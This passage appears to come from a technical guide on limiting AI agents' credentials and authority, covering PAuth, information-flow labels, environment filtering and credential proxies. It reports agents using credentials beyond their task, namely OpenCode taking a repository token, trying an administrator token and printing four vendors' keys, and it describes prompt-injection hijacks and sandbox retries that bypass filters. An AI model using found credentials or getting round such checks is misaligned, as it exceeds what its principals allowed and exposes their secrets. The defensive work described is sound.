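Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth, in which the user approves the task once and each service works out for itself which calls the task requires:

1. The user reviews and signs the text of the task. A proxy sends it to every service involved, along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program. This model sees no web pages or messages, so an attacker can't plant instructions there for it to follow.
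3. A fixed procedure, with no model involved, extracts the call that the service should expect. The result, called a slice, includes the formula for each argument and any condition that must hold.
4. When a service returns a value to the agent, it adds a signed envelope that records the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent attaches these envelopes to later calls. The receiving service verifies the signatures, computes the expected arguments and compares them with the ones it received.
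6. If they match, the service performs the call. If they don't, it asks the user.

For the credit card payment, the bank expects a transfer to the card company of the balance divided by four. The card company returns a balance of 400 dollars in a signed envelope, so the bank computes $400 / 4 = 100$. The table compares this check with a plain scope:

| Call to the bank | With the scope `transfer` | With PAuth |
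|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars to the card company | Accepted | Accepted |
| 101 dollars to the card company | Accepted | The bank asks the user |
| 100 dollars to anyone else | Accepted | The bank asks the user |

The agent can't justify a payment of 101 dollars by inventing a balance of 404, because it can't produce the card company's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks. Most came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated banking, chat, travel and office applications while attackers plant instructions in the data. Five new shopping tasks involved both a shop and a bank. In one, the agent had to buy the cheapest item under $80. Because the task didn't state the final price, the bank had to check the product list, the budget and the cart total through the shop's envelopes.

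PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user. It blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed an argument, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition. Blocking a call meant asking the user to approve it, so a user who approves without reading would still let it through. The prompt would at least show the amount and the recipient, which an OAuth consent page for `transfer` does not.

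The test favours PAuth, because Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark and rewrote vague tasks to make them precise. For example, they changed an instruction to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" so that it named the channels. With the original wording, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 tasks without a question. The adversarial calls were also bound to fail if the service's model had translated the task correctly, because the remaining steps are an exact comparison. The main empirical result is therefore that GPT-4.1 translated 100 clear tasks correctly. Three other models also made no errors on the parts of the benchmark they were given.

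PAuth assumes that services report their own data honestly and that the user reads the task carefully before signing it. The second assumption may be weaker. If a task refers to "the third address in my contacts file", the services won't have the address in advance. The agent can look it up, insert it in the task and ask the user to confirm the new text. A hijacked agent could insert the attacker's address instead, and the user would have to notice that it was wrong.

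Sharma and colleagues also argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, because a wrong formula is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This holds for random errors, but it is less reassuring if the agent and the service use similar models that misread a sentence in the same way. In another test task, the user asks for a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and the slice selects the first incoming payment of exactly that amount. If two people had each sent 10 dollars, the bank would approve a refund to whoever came first in the list, because the envelope proves only where the value came from, not that the user meant it.

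PAuth would probably suit payments and bookings better than coding. The service can't predict text that a model writes during the task, so PAuth represents it with a placeholder that matches nothing. For the failing test, the code host would presumably have to ask the developer about every change the agent writes. PAuth also reveals the task's text to every service involved. The translation costs an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model and the kind of task.

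### Hijacked requests and harmful results

Checks on arguments also affect how researchers measure harm. When Hagverdiyev replayed the same requests under different tokens, the limited ones blocked every request outside the task. To separate the model's failure from its result, Hagverdiyev defines two quantities. If $I_t$ is what task $t$ permits, a request $q$ under policy $p$ has

$$C(q,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \notin I_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad H(q,p,t) = \begin{cases} C(q,t) & \text{if the service executes } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

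$C$ records whether the model chose a request outside the task, and $H$ records whether harm followed. A narrower token can change $H$ but not $C$. Many evaluations report only one attack success rate, which can fall because the model did not follow the attack, the service rejected the request, or the request failed for an unrelated reason.

In this experiment, however, $I_t$ lists only actions and resources. If a task permits a payment from an account and the model pays ten times the correct amount, both $C$ and $H$ are 0. The result of zero harmful executions therefore doesn't cover wrong amounts, repeated payments or private data in a permitted message.

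In an earlier pilot, Hagverdiyev saw a model make the same legitimate payment twice under a limited token. A second pilot added a limit on the number of payments, but no model reached it, so the pilot didn't show how much such a limit helps. To catch a duplicate, a service needs a record of past calls, which a scope check doesn't keep. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps a permanent log of events, so its rules can require that a particular event has or hasn't already happened.

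Hagverdiyev also tried six AgentDojo tasks with one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Attacks succeeded, by AgentDojo's scoring, in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the limited one. But the model completed the user's task in only 5 of those runs with the broad token and 6 with the limited one, and in only 9 of 24 runs without an attack. A model this weak often fails before it reaches the attacker's text, so the comparison adds little to the larger experiment.

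### Authority that a permitted call returns

A call can match the task in every argument and still give the agent more access than anyone intended. Suppose a user allows an agent to create one cloud machine for up to 20 dollars. The agent makes exactly that request, and the provider returns a machine with an administrator's credential attached. If the agent held the credentials $H$ before and the new one is $c'$, its reach grows from $R(H)$ to

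$$R(H) \cup R(c').$$

A check on the price or the scope of the request can't detect this, because the same request could also have returned a machine with read-only access. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, therefore propose a second decision after the call succeeds:

1. A broker between the agent and the provider receives the new resource and keeps it away from the agent.
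2. The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, including its identity, network access and ability to create further credentials.
3. The broker adds those abilities to everything the agent already holds and checks the total against the user's limits.
4. If the total is acceptable, the agent receives a reference to the resource. The credential stays with the broker.
5. The broker checks the limits again each time the agent uses the resource.

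The third step matters because resources can be acceptable separately but not together. An agent could open four free accounts under different names when the user allowed one, and a spending limit would not prevent this. A spending limit can also fail after a refund, because the agent gets its budget back while the credential it bought may still work. The broker therefore keeps counting that credential until the provider confirms that nobody can use it.

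Zhu and Wang wrote 20 acceptable and 40 unsafe sequences of events, covering services, API quotas, computing, credentials and sub-agents. Their system accepted all 20 and rejected all 40. In a separate test with local containers, it completed both acceptable cases and started no container without permission in the 16 unsafe ones. Neither test used a real cloud provider or had a live model choose the actions. Like the PAuth result, the scores mostly show that a program follows rules its designers wrote.

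The method also needs information that current protocols seldom provide. Zhu and Wang checked 32 parts of public specifications and benchmarks, including MCP, for 39 facts that the broker needs about a new resource. The fact was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks. The system rejects a resource if it can't establish what the resource does, so an incomplete answer from a provider would stop legitimate work.

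Developers can get some of this protection from ordinary permissions. Amazon's cloud service, for example, has one permission for launching a machine and another for giving that machine a role, which determines what the machine can access. An agent with only the first permission can launch machines but can't give them an administrator's role. Google also requires a separate permission to attach an identity to a resource.

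### Leaks through permitted tools

An agent that answers customers' questions may need one scope to read a private database and another to post on a public issue tracker. Together, these scopes let a hijacked agent copy a customer's record into a public comment, and each service receives only its own request, which the token permits.

The number of possible leaks grows faster than the number of permissions. If an agent can read $m$ private sources and write to $n$ places that outsiders can see, there are $m \times n$ ways for private data to get out. Suppose that repository 12 in the running example is public and that all four tool servers are attached. The agent can read five private sources, namely three cloud accounts, the database and the mailbox. It can publish by writing to the repository or sending mail, which gives

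$$5 \times 2 = 10$$

possible leaks, not counting public storage in the cloud accounts. Taking away permission to send mail leaves five. Attaching only the code host's server leaves none, because the agent then has nothing private to read there.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs an API key to deploy software. An access rule has to let the agent use the key, but the developer also wants a rule that the agent can send it only to the deployment service.

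Information-flow control provides such rules by attaching a label to each piece of data and to anything derived from it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a version for agents with two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source. The other lists the people who may read it. If text $z$ draws on $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read $z$:

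$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

For instance, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a database record, and Ben, Carla and David may read a project note, a summary of both can go to Ben and Carla. Before each call, the system applies one of two rules:

- An action with consequences, such as deleting a file, is allowed only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
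- A call that sends data out is allowed if every recipient may read the data, or if no untrusted data influenced the decision.

If a customer's message tricks the agent into trying to post a record publicly, the system blocks the post because both conditions in the second rule fail. The message has made the agent's context untrusted, and the public is not allowed to read the record.

The second condition lets users share their own data when they ask an agent to. But it also lets an agent that has read only trusted data send a private record to anyone by mistake. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the model making the plan is trustworthy, so their rules address prompt injection but not an agent that oversteps on its own.

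### What flow checks cost

Labels are hard to keep precise because nobody can reliably determine which inputs influenced a model's output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, after an agent has read one private file and one stranger's email, everything it writes must be labeled both private and untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls this label explosion and describes tracking labels precisely through a language model as an unsolved problem.

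Some systems delay the problem by hiding untrusted data from the planning model. The model sees only a variable name, which it can pass to a tool. For example, it can save an email to a folder without reading it. Once the model has to read the email to decide what to do next, the restriction applies to the rest of its work.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, flow checks of this kind reduced the completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the evaluations were unfair because they stopped the protected agent at every violation but let the unprotected one act as if a person had approved all its calls. If a person can approve the blocked calls, a basic flow check doesn't lower the completion rate. It also needs up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than a system that asks about every consequential action.

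The agent Prudentia takes the flow-control rules into account when it plans. Compared with FIDES, the flow-control system it builds on, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals and completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. Part of the reduction comes from asking users to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the email, that one approval covers it too. The experiments counted approvals without involving real people and assumed that users would approve every call in a successful run.

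Dividing work among agents can keep private sources away from public outlets, but it only partly reduces the spread of labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls in groups of 5 to 20 agents, assuming that an agent stays marked as sensitive once it has received sensitive data. In a 20-call task with five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls marked as sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when messages passed through a central agent than when agents were connected directly.

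Adding agents reduced the share, and so did assigning the sensitive tools to a few of them. But if every agent connects directly to every other, a monitor has to watch 10 connections for five agents and 190 for twenty. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading. Gregory and colleagues used no language model and counted every call marked as sensitive as a loss, although a real system would allow some of those calls. Their figures can therefore be used to compare how much different designs spread labels, but not to estimate how much work an agent would fail to finish.

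Rules about data flows eventually need exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Declassification permits a specified release of private data, and endorsement lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Kolluri and colleagues allow endorsement but leave out general declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends on who will receive the data and why. That seems sensible, although the user has to answer more questions.

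*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) takes another approach to reducing those questions. Its system marks every record in a private store and checks each outgoing call before it runs. A language model judges whether the outgoing text reveals a protected record, and the system consults the owner only if a real decision is necessary. A model can recognise a paraphrase that a pattern search would miss, but it can also make mistakes, and an attacker may try to word a leak to get past it.

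### The case for plain scopes

Many services already support scopes, and checking one requires no language model, no record of past calls and no labels on data. The service compares the request with a list and gives the same answer every time. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the median request took about 2 milliseconds with either the broad or the limited token, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate policy program made the decision. These times were measured locally and include the requested operation, but they suggest that the scope check takes almost no time.

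The alternatives need more cooperation. RFC 9396 leaves each service to define its own types of permission and includes no standard way for a client to find out what fields a type requires, so developers have to agree on this separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft, proposes a way for clients to look up the types automatically. This would help an agent that connects to many services, but only once those services have defined the types.

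PAuth requires a language model and additional software at every service that uses it. An organisation can put a proxy in front of a service that hasn't adopted PAuth, and the proxy checks the calls and holds the OAuth token. The protection fails if someone compromises or bypasses the proxy.

Plain scopes are enough for many tasks if a wrong argument does little damage and the agent can't both read private data and publish. For the failing test, the developer can also have the agent write to a separate branch, and then review the change before merging it. Payments justify more work, because even a cap of 500 dollars lets an agent pay 499 when the user asked for 100. A bank already has the amount and recipient of each transfer, so it can check both against the user's approval without tracking everything the agent has read.

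## Removing secrets from the environment of the agent's commands

A harness can start each command without the credentials it doesn't need, a technique called secret-stripping. Scopes and argument checks take effect later, at the service, after a program has presented a credential. A test run that never receives the mail token can't send mail with it, however broad the token's scopes are. Secret-stripping needs no support from the service, but it only works if the command can't get the same secret somewhere else.

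### How a command gets every key

A command gets a copy of the harness's environment variables unless the harness supplies a different list. The command passes a copy to its own child processes in the same way, so a variable that a developer exports once in a terminal reaches every program started below it:

```
terminal                      exports 10 variables
└─ harness                    receives 10
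   └─ shell                   receives 10
      └─ package manager      receives 10
         └─ install script    receives 10
```

Most agent tools fit this pattern. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions that harness developers face, describes tools as child processes, except for some file tools, which run inside the harness.

Any code in a process can read all of that process's environment variables. A test run loads the project's dependencies, and a package install often runs scripts that the packages' developers wrote. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test may therefore be letting code from many strangers read a cloud key stored in those variables. Running the tests by hand carries the same risk, but with an agent, the model can also print the variables, either because it follows instructions hidden in text it reads or because it is debugging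 an error.

Because each process has its own copy of the environment, a change in a child never affects the parent. If the agent's command begins with `unset MAIL_TOKEN`, the next command gets the token again. The parent can't remove a variable from a running child either, so a development server that the agent started in the background keeps the variables it started with. The harness therefore has to remove a secret before it starts the command. Similarly, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can load variables from a settings file, but deleting one from the file has no effect until the next launch, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*.

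### The filter step by step

A typical filter works like this:

1. The harness takes a starting list, which can be all of its own variables, a small core such as `PATH` and `HOME`, or nothing.
2. It removes every variable whose name matches a denylist pattern. The pattern `AWS_*`, for example, matches every name that begins with `AWS_`.
3. It adds the variables that the command needs, or gives existing ones new values.
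4. If there is an allowlist, it removes every variable whose name isn't on it.
5. It starts the process with the resulting list.

Let $E$ be the starting list, $D$ the variables that match the denylist, $S$ the ones the harness sets itself, and $A$ the variables that the allowlist permits (all of them, if there is no allowlist). The process receives

$$E' = \big((E \setminus D) \cup S\big) \cap A.$$

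The order of the steps affects which variables a command receives. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* has a sample filter for its coding agent Codex CLI that starts from an empty list, sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, and allows only `PATH` and `HOME`. In the order above, the command receives only `PATH`. The allowlist removes `MY_FLAG`, and it can't add `HOME`, which the filter never set. If the harness set its variables last, the command would also receive `MY_FLAG`.

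The table shows two simple filters applied separately to ten invented variables from the developer's terminal. The denylist removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, and the allowlist keeps only `PATH` and `HOME`.

| Variable | What it holds | Does the task need it? | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders that contain programs | Yes | Passes | Passes |
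| `HOME` | Location of the home directory | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| `JAVA_HOME` | Location of Java | Yes | Passes | Removed |
| `APP_ENV` | The word `test` | Yes | Passes | Removed |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` | A setting for a text-processing library | No | Removed | Removed |
| `CODE_HOST_TOKEN` | Token for repository 12 | Yes, to push the fix | Removed | Removed |
| `CLOUD_SECRET_KEY` | Key to three cloud accounts | No | Removed | Removed |
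| `DATABASE_URL` | Database address with its password | No | Passes | Removed |
| `MAIL_TOKEN` | Token for the mailbox | No | Removed | Removed |
| `MODEL_API_KEY` | Model-provider key | Only the harness does | Removed | Removed |

The denylist misses the database password. `DATABASE_URL` sounds like an ordinary address, but its value can include a password, such as the `s3cr3t` in `app:s3cr3t@db.example/orders`. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, a post on a blog about Codex, recommends adding patterns for `DATABASE_URL`, `REDIS_URL` and `PGPASSWORD`, because the three words don't catch them. A developer can add more names, but only for secrets that somebody has thought of. The denylist also removes the harmless `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` because its name contains TOKEN.

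The allowlist blocks all five secrets but breaks the build. Without `JAVA_HOME`, a build tool may stop because it can't find Java. Losing `APP_ENV` could be worse, because the application might start with its development settings and the tests could pass or fail for the wrong reason.

An allowlist is the better choice for an agent that reads untrusted text, because a missing entry usually causes an error that someone notices and fixes. A secret missing from a denylist leaks without any sign. However, a vendor can ship a denylist that works in most projects without setup, whereas each project needs its own allowlist.

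Some environment variables are dangerous even though they hold no secret. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load extra code when it starts, so an attacker who can set it can take over a trusted program. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference* describes a filter for agents and MCP servers that removes secrets by default and can also remove such variables. An allowlist blocks them unless someone adds them to it.

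### When the filter removes something the agent needs

Both filters in the table remove the code-hosting token, which the agent needs to push its fix. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that tools that rely on `GITHUB_TOKEN`, or on a token for the error-tracking service Sentry, then fail with authentication errors that don't mention the filter.

A person who sees that message will probably check the settings, but an agent may look for another credential, such as the colleague's token in the continuation audits. The harness can reduce this risk by telling the model which variables it removed and that it did so on purpose. The variable names alone don't reveal the secret values.

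To let the token through in Codex, the developer might add it to the allowlist, but this isn't enough if the filter for KEY, SECRET and TOKEN is on. That filter runs first, and the allowlist can't bring back a variable that is already gone. The `set` option could add the token again, but then its value would sit in the configuration file in plain text. By OpenAI's documented rules, the following configuration avoids both problems:

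```
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = true

[shell_environment_policy.filters]
"PATH" = "include"
"HOME" = "include"
"JAVA_HOME" = "include"
"APP_ENV" = "include"
"CODE_HOST_TOKEN" = "include"
```

The third line turns off the automatic filter. This is safe here because the `include` entries form an allowlist, so commands receive only these five variables and not the other five. If the entries were deleted but the third line kept, commands would receive all ten.

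### What current products remove

Codex can remove environment variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, but OpenAI's documentation has given two different defaults for this filter. A version of OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* from May 2026 has the filter on by default, and Vaughan's posts from April and July describe the same default. A version from September 2026, published in Chinese as OpenAI's *示例配置* with its comments in English, has the filter off by default. Under the newer version, Codex passes every variable to every command unless the user changes the settings.

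OpenAI may have changed the program or corrected a mistake in the page. The newer version of the page also drops the claim that values from `set` always take precedence, and states that the allowlist can still remove them. Users can avoid the uncertainty by setting `ignore_default_excludes` explicitly. The name is a double negative, so `false` turns the filter on.

Codex has separate environment settings for local MCP servers. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists one option that sets environment variables to fixed values for a server and another that names additional variables to forward to it. The developer can use these options to implement per-tool credentials by giving the mail server only the mail token.

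If the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1, Claude Code removes secrets from the environment of the processes it starts. It removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials, other variables that it recognises as credentials, and passwords in package registry addresses. The setting covers shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the user has attached to events in the harness. The harness keeps the credentials so that it can still call the model.

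The handling of registry addresses does more than filter by name, because the secret is only part of the value. Anthropic doesn't list the rules for recognising other credentials, so a developer shouldn't assume that they catch `DATABASE_URL`. The switch could also break a local MCP server that takes its token from the inherited environment.

Anthropic's GitHub action, which runs Claude Code in automated builds, turns the switch on automatically when the owner lets people without write access to the repository trigger the action. This is a sensible place to start, because a stranger can then write text that the agent will read. A developer whose agent reads public issues on a laptop faces a similar danger but has to turn the switch on by hand.

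Claude Code's sandbox provides a second filter: before each shell command runs, it removes any environment variables the user has listed. The same list can name files that commands may not read. Anthropic supplies no default list, and the sandbox is off by default. An organisation can add entries for all its developers, and individual developers can't remove those entries through their own settings.

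When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, where the filter's rules don't apply. An authentication error caused by the filter could therefore lead to a retry with the secret restored. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a second model approves the retry, or it runs without approval. Users can turn off these retries.

According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex provides the secrets that a user configures for the environment only during a setup phase, and removes them before the agent starts. Setup can use the network to install dependencies. The agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access. A hijacked model can't read a removed variable, but a malicious package installed during setup can read the secrets and send them over the network. A setup script can also write a secret to a file that the agent finds later.

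| Product and setting | Default | What it removes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, `shell_environment_policy` | Passes everything, in the newest documentation | Names with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN if turned on, plus the user's patterns | Commands that Codex starts |
| Claude Code, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` | Off | Variables that it recognises as credentials | Shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers |
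| Claude Code, sandbox credential list | Empty, with the sandbox off | Listed variables and files | Shell commands in the sandbox |
| Codex cloud, environment secrets | On | All secrets configured for the environment | The whole agent phase |

A developer can check which environment variables reach the agent's commands by asking the agent to run `compgen -e` in the Bash shell. This prints the names of the exported variables without their values, so the check doesn't put secrets into the conversation. The agent has to run the command, because one the user types may run outside the sandbox.

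### What one agent did with four keys

Even a study of security boundaries can leave secrets in the environment by accident. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of written rules controls what coding agents do. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) ran in containers that could reach only the model vendor and a simulated service, with the vendors' permission prompts turned off. For most of the boundary tests, a filter outside the agents checked each request and blocked forbidden ones.

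The test program mistakenly left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. Claude Code needed none of them, and each of the other agents needed only its own vendor's key. In one run, OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another vendor's key, and none of the keys appeared in a request to the simulated service.

DeepSeek's servers probably still received the keys of three other companies, because a harness normally sends a command's output to the model provider with the next request. The filter in front of the simulated service couldn't have prevented this, because requests to the model didn't pass through it.

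The run shows that an agent can expose keys without any attack on the keys. One printout in a study with 807 recorded steps doesn't establish how often this happens. Dhuri didn't set out to measure it, and the tasks gave the agents little reason to inspect their environment. Passing each agent only its own vendor's key would have limited the printout to one key, which the provider already knew.

### Masking a secret in the output

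A harness can also hide a secret after a command has printed it, by replacing a known value, or text that looks like a token, with a marker. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth* that version 0.147 of Codex scrubs bearer tokens from its display.

The command still has the real value, though, and can send it over the network or write it to a file before the harness masks anything. Masking also depends on recognising the secret in the text. If a command prints the key in another encoding or splits it across two lines, a simple search won't find it.

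If the harness masks secrets only on the screen, someone looking over the developer's shoulder can't read them, but the model and the logs may still receive them. Masking the output before adding it to the conversation keeps the secrets off the screen, out of the logs and away from the model provider. This would have helped in the OpenCode run, where the agent printed the keys in plain text.

Masking is therefore mainly useful against accidents. It's worth having for secrets that a command needs, since the harness can't remove those. Removal is better for the rest, because the command then has nothing to print. Anthropic also uses "mask" for a different feature, a kind of credential proxy that gives the command a placeholder instead of the real value.

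### Copies that the filter leaves behind

Filtering the environment removes one copy of a secret. On the machines that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware infected, GitGuardian found each valid secret in about eight places on average. Let $V$ be the credentials left in the filtered environment and $F$ those that commands can find elsewhere, for example in files. The commands' reach is then

$$R(V \cup F).$$

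The most common remaining copies of a secret are in files that the developer or an ordinary tool wrote. Many command-line tools look for a credential in the environment first and then in a file in the home directory. If the harness removes the cloud variables but leaves the cloud tool's credentials file readable, the tool will often work as before. An application may also load a `.env` file, which puts the database password back into its environment after the filter has run.

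A login shell can undo the filter in a similar way, because it reads the user's profile when it starts, and developers often export keys there. Codex allows commands to request a login shell by default, and OpenAI suggests turning this off as an optional extra protection.

Agents do use credentials they find in files. In all five runs of one of Dhuri's tests without the written rules, OpenCode took an access token from the repository and used it. In five runs with the rules, no token reached the service. OpenCode tried once to use an administrator's token from a backup file, but the filter in front of the service blocked it. Dhuri acknowledges that five runs are too few to credit the rules with the difference, but they show that an agent may use a forgotten token.

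The developer has to block both shell commands and the agent's file tools from reading these files. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files. A rule that stops commands from reading a file doesn't stop Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permissions. Docker describes the reverse problem in its agent software, where an `.agentsignore` file hides secrets from the agent's file tools, but an agent with a shell can still print them with `cat`.

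Joshi's checklist for harnesses includes hiding login storage locations from every tool. Joshi's own harness fails this item, and Joshi lists the problem as unresolved. This is one developer's assessment of one harness, but it is consistent with the split between shell and file tools in the other two products.

The harness also creates copies of its own:

- **Shell snapshots.** Codex saves the state of the shell by default so that repeated commands start faster. Vaughan warns that these snapshots keep API keys in plain text. Filtering what a command receives doesn't clean a snapshot already on the disk.
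- **Saved approvals.** When a user permanently allows a command, Codex records it in a rules file, according to OpenAI. If the user approved a command with a password among its arguments, the password may be stored there too.
- **Shared settings.** Claude Code can read variables from a project's settings file, which the team normally commits to the repository. A key in that file reaches everyone who can read the repository.
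- **Login files.** Codex stores its own login in a file by default. Users can choose the operating system's keychain instead.
- **Transcripts and logs.** Codex saves session transcripts by default. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, in a version from August 2025, gives 30 days as the default time that Claude Code keeps them. A company can also export Codex's activity to its own logging system, and those records include a snippet of each tool's output.

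Users can turn off several of these features. Codex has settings for snapshots and transcripts, and Claude Code has a variable that stops it from writing transcripts. Turning a feature off either slows the agent somewhat or prevents users from resuming an earlier session.

Secrets are harder to remove from the model's context. Spence points out in *nopeek* that Claude Code sends all shell output, including any secrets, to Anthropic's servers. The model can repeat a secret from the conversation in a later tool call, perhaps to a different service. The developer can delete the local transcript but can't be sure of removing the provider's copy, so the safe response is to revoke the credential and issue a new one.

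The last copy of the secrets is in the harness's own environment, which still holds everything the developer exported even if commands receive a filtered list. A command that runs under the same user account may be able to inspect the harness unless the operating system separates the two. For this reason, Claude Code's switch also isolates shell commands from other processes on Linux. As a side effect, those commands can't list or stop programs outside their own group.

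Developers can avoid part of this problem by starting the harness from a terminal whose environment never contained unnecessary keys, such as the mail token. The harness still needs the model-provider key.

### The running example after stripping

The developer's narrower code-hosting token left the agent with 13 pairs of resources and actions. Removing the cloud, database and mail credentials takes away $6 + 2 + 2 = 10$, which leaves two pairs for repository 12 and one for the model. The task and the harness need all three, so the over-privilege is zero by this count. The result depends on how thoroughly the developer removes the secrets:

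| What the developer does | Credentials still available | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the environment unchanged | All five | 13 |
| Uses the three-word denylist and lets the code-hosting token through | Code host, database, model | 5 |
| Uses the five-variable allowlist, but leaves the cloud tool's credentials file and a `.env` file readable | Code host, cloud, database, model | 11 |
| Uses the allowlist and blocks both files | Code host, model | 3 |

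The second and fourth rows assume that no other copies of the secrets exist. The third row has a stricter filter than the second but a worse result, because credential files restore eight of the ten pairs the filter removed. A developer with limited time should therefore look for credential files before refining the patterns.

Leaving the cloud, database and mail servers unattached also reduced the model's reach from 13 pairs to three, but only if the model could not find their keys with a shell command. An agent with both a shell and tool servers needs both measures, because if the developer closes only one route, the model can still use a credential through the other.

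The count of three pairs also combines the harness and its commands. Only the harness needs the model-provider key, so the commands should reach only the two pairs on repository 12. But every command receives the code-hosting token, including the test run and any package it installs, although only the push needs it. The developer could remove this token from the commands' environment too and push the finished branch by hand, or keep it in a credential proxy that adds it to approved requests.

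## Credential proxies that keep secrets outside the sandbox

Unlike environment filtering, a credential proxy can protect a credential that a command needs, such as the code-hosting token for `git push`. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and receives the command's request. It checks it against a rule and adds the real credential before forwarding the request, so the push succeeds without the command ever holding the token.

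### One push through a proxy

Suppose the agent has fixed the test in repository 12, and the proxy is the sandbox's only route to the network. Git sends a push as two web requests. The second contains the new commits, and it leaves the command like this:

```
POST /repo12.git/git-receive-pack HTTP/1.1
Host: api.code.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-code-host
Content-Type: application/x-git-receive-pack-request
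```

The code host receives this:

```
POST /repo12.git/git-receive-pack HTTP/1.1
Host: api.code.example
Authorization: Bearer (the real token for repository 12)
Content-Type: application/x-git-receive-pack-request
```

In between, the proxy does the following:

1. It checks that `api.code.example` is on its list of allowed destinations.
2. It checks that the rule for this destination permits the method and the path.
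3. It replaces the placeholder with the real token. In some designs the command sends no credential at all, and the proxy adds the whole `Authorization` line.
4. It opens its own encrypted connection to the code host and sends the request.
5. It passes the code host's response back to the command.

If either check fails, the proxy refuses the request and does not send the token. The code host still checks the token's audience and scopes, so the proxy's rule adds to the token's own limits.

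The rule in step 2 needs some care, because the method doesn't reliably separate reading from writing. Git uses POST for both:

| Method | Path | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GET | `/repo12.git/info/refs` | Starts a fetch or a push |
| POST | `/repo12.git/git-upload-pack` | Fetches code |
| POST | `/repo12.git/git-receive-pack` | Pushes code |

A rule that allows only GET would stop the agent from fetching code as well as from pushing it. To give an agent read-only access, the developer has to allow the requests in the first two rows and leave out the third. Services that use the query language GraphQL are harder to restrict because they usually take reads and writes as POST requests to the same path, so the proxy has to examine the body to tell them apart.

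### Opening encrypted requests

Almost all of these requests use HTTPS, which prevents anyone between the client and the service from reading or changing them. The proxy therefore has to end the encrypted connection itself and start another. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how the network company does this for agents that run in its sandboxes:

1. For each sandbox, Cloudflare creates a certificate authority, which can vouch for the identity of any server, and adds it to the authorities that the sandbox trusts.
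2. When a command connects to the code host, Cloudflare's proxy answers with a certificate in the code host's name, signed by that authority.
3. The command accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it and makes its changes.

The authority's private key stays in a process outside the sandbox and is used only for that sandbox. If the key leaked, an attacker could impersonate services only to that sandbox.

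Some programs reject the substitute certificate. sandbox0's *Network Policy*, the documentation of another sandbox product, lists programs that accept only one particular certificate for a service (certificate pinning) and programs that don't trust the added authority. The proxy can also read everything the agent sends and receives through it, including private code, so the developer has to trust whoever runs the proxy with more than the credentials.

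### Where existing designs keep the secret

Cloudflare's customers write a short program, called a handler, for each destination. The handler runs outside the sandbox, and the secret is stored in the handler's environment. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, the proxy first refuses any destination on a denylist, then any that is missing from the allowlist, if there is one, and only then runs the handler. Handlers can look up a different key for each sandbox. A customer can also attach a handler while the agent installs its dependencies and remove it afterwards.

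The sample handler in that guide adds the secret to every request for `github.com`, whatever its method or path. A developer who copies it protects the secret from theft but doesn't limit how the agent can use it. Sandboxes also have open internet access by default, so the developer has to restrict other destinations separately.

Handlers are most useful where a service's own permissions are too coarse, because the customer can write the missing limits in code. For example, GitHub's OAuth scopes don't offer read-only access to source code, but a handler could provide it by refusing pushes.

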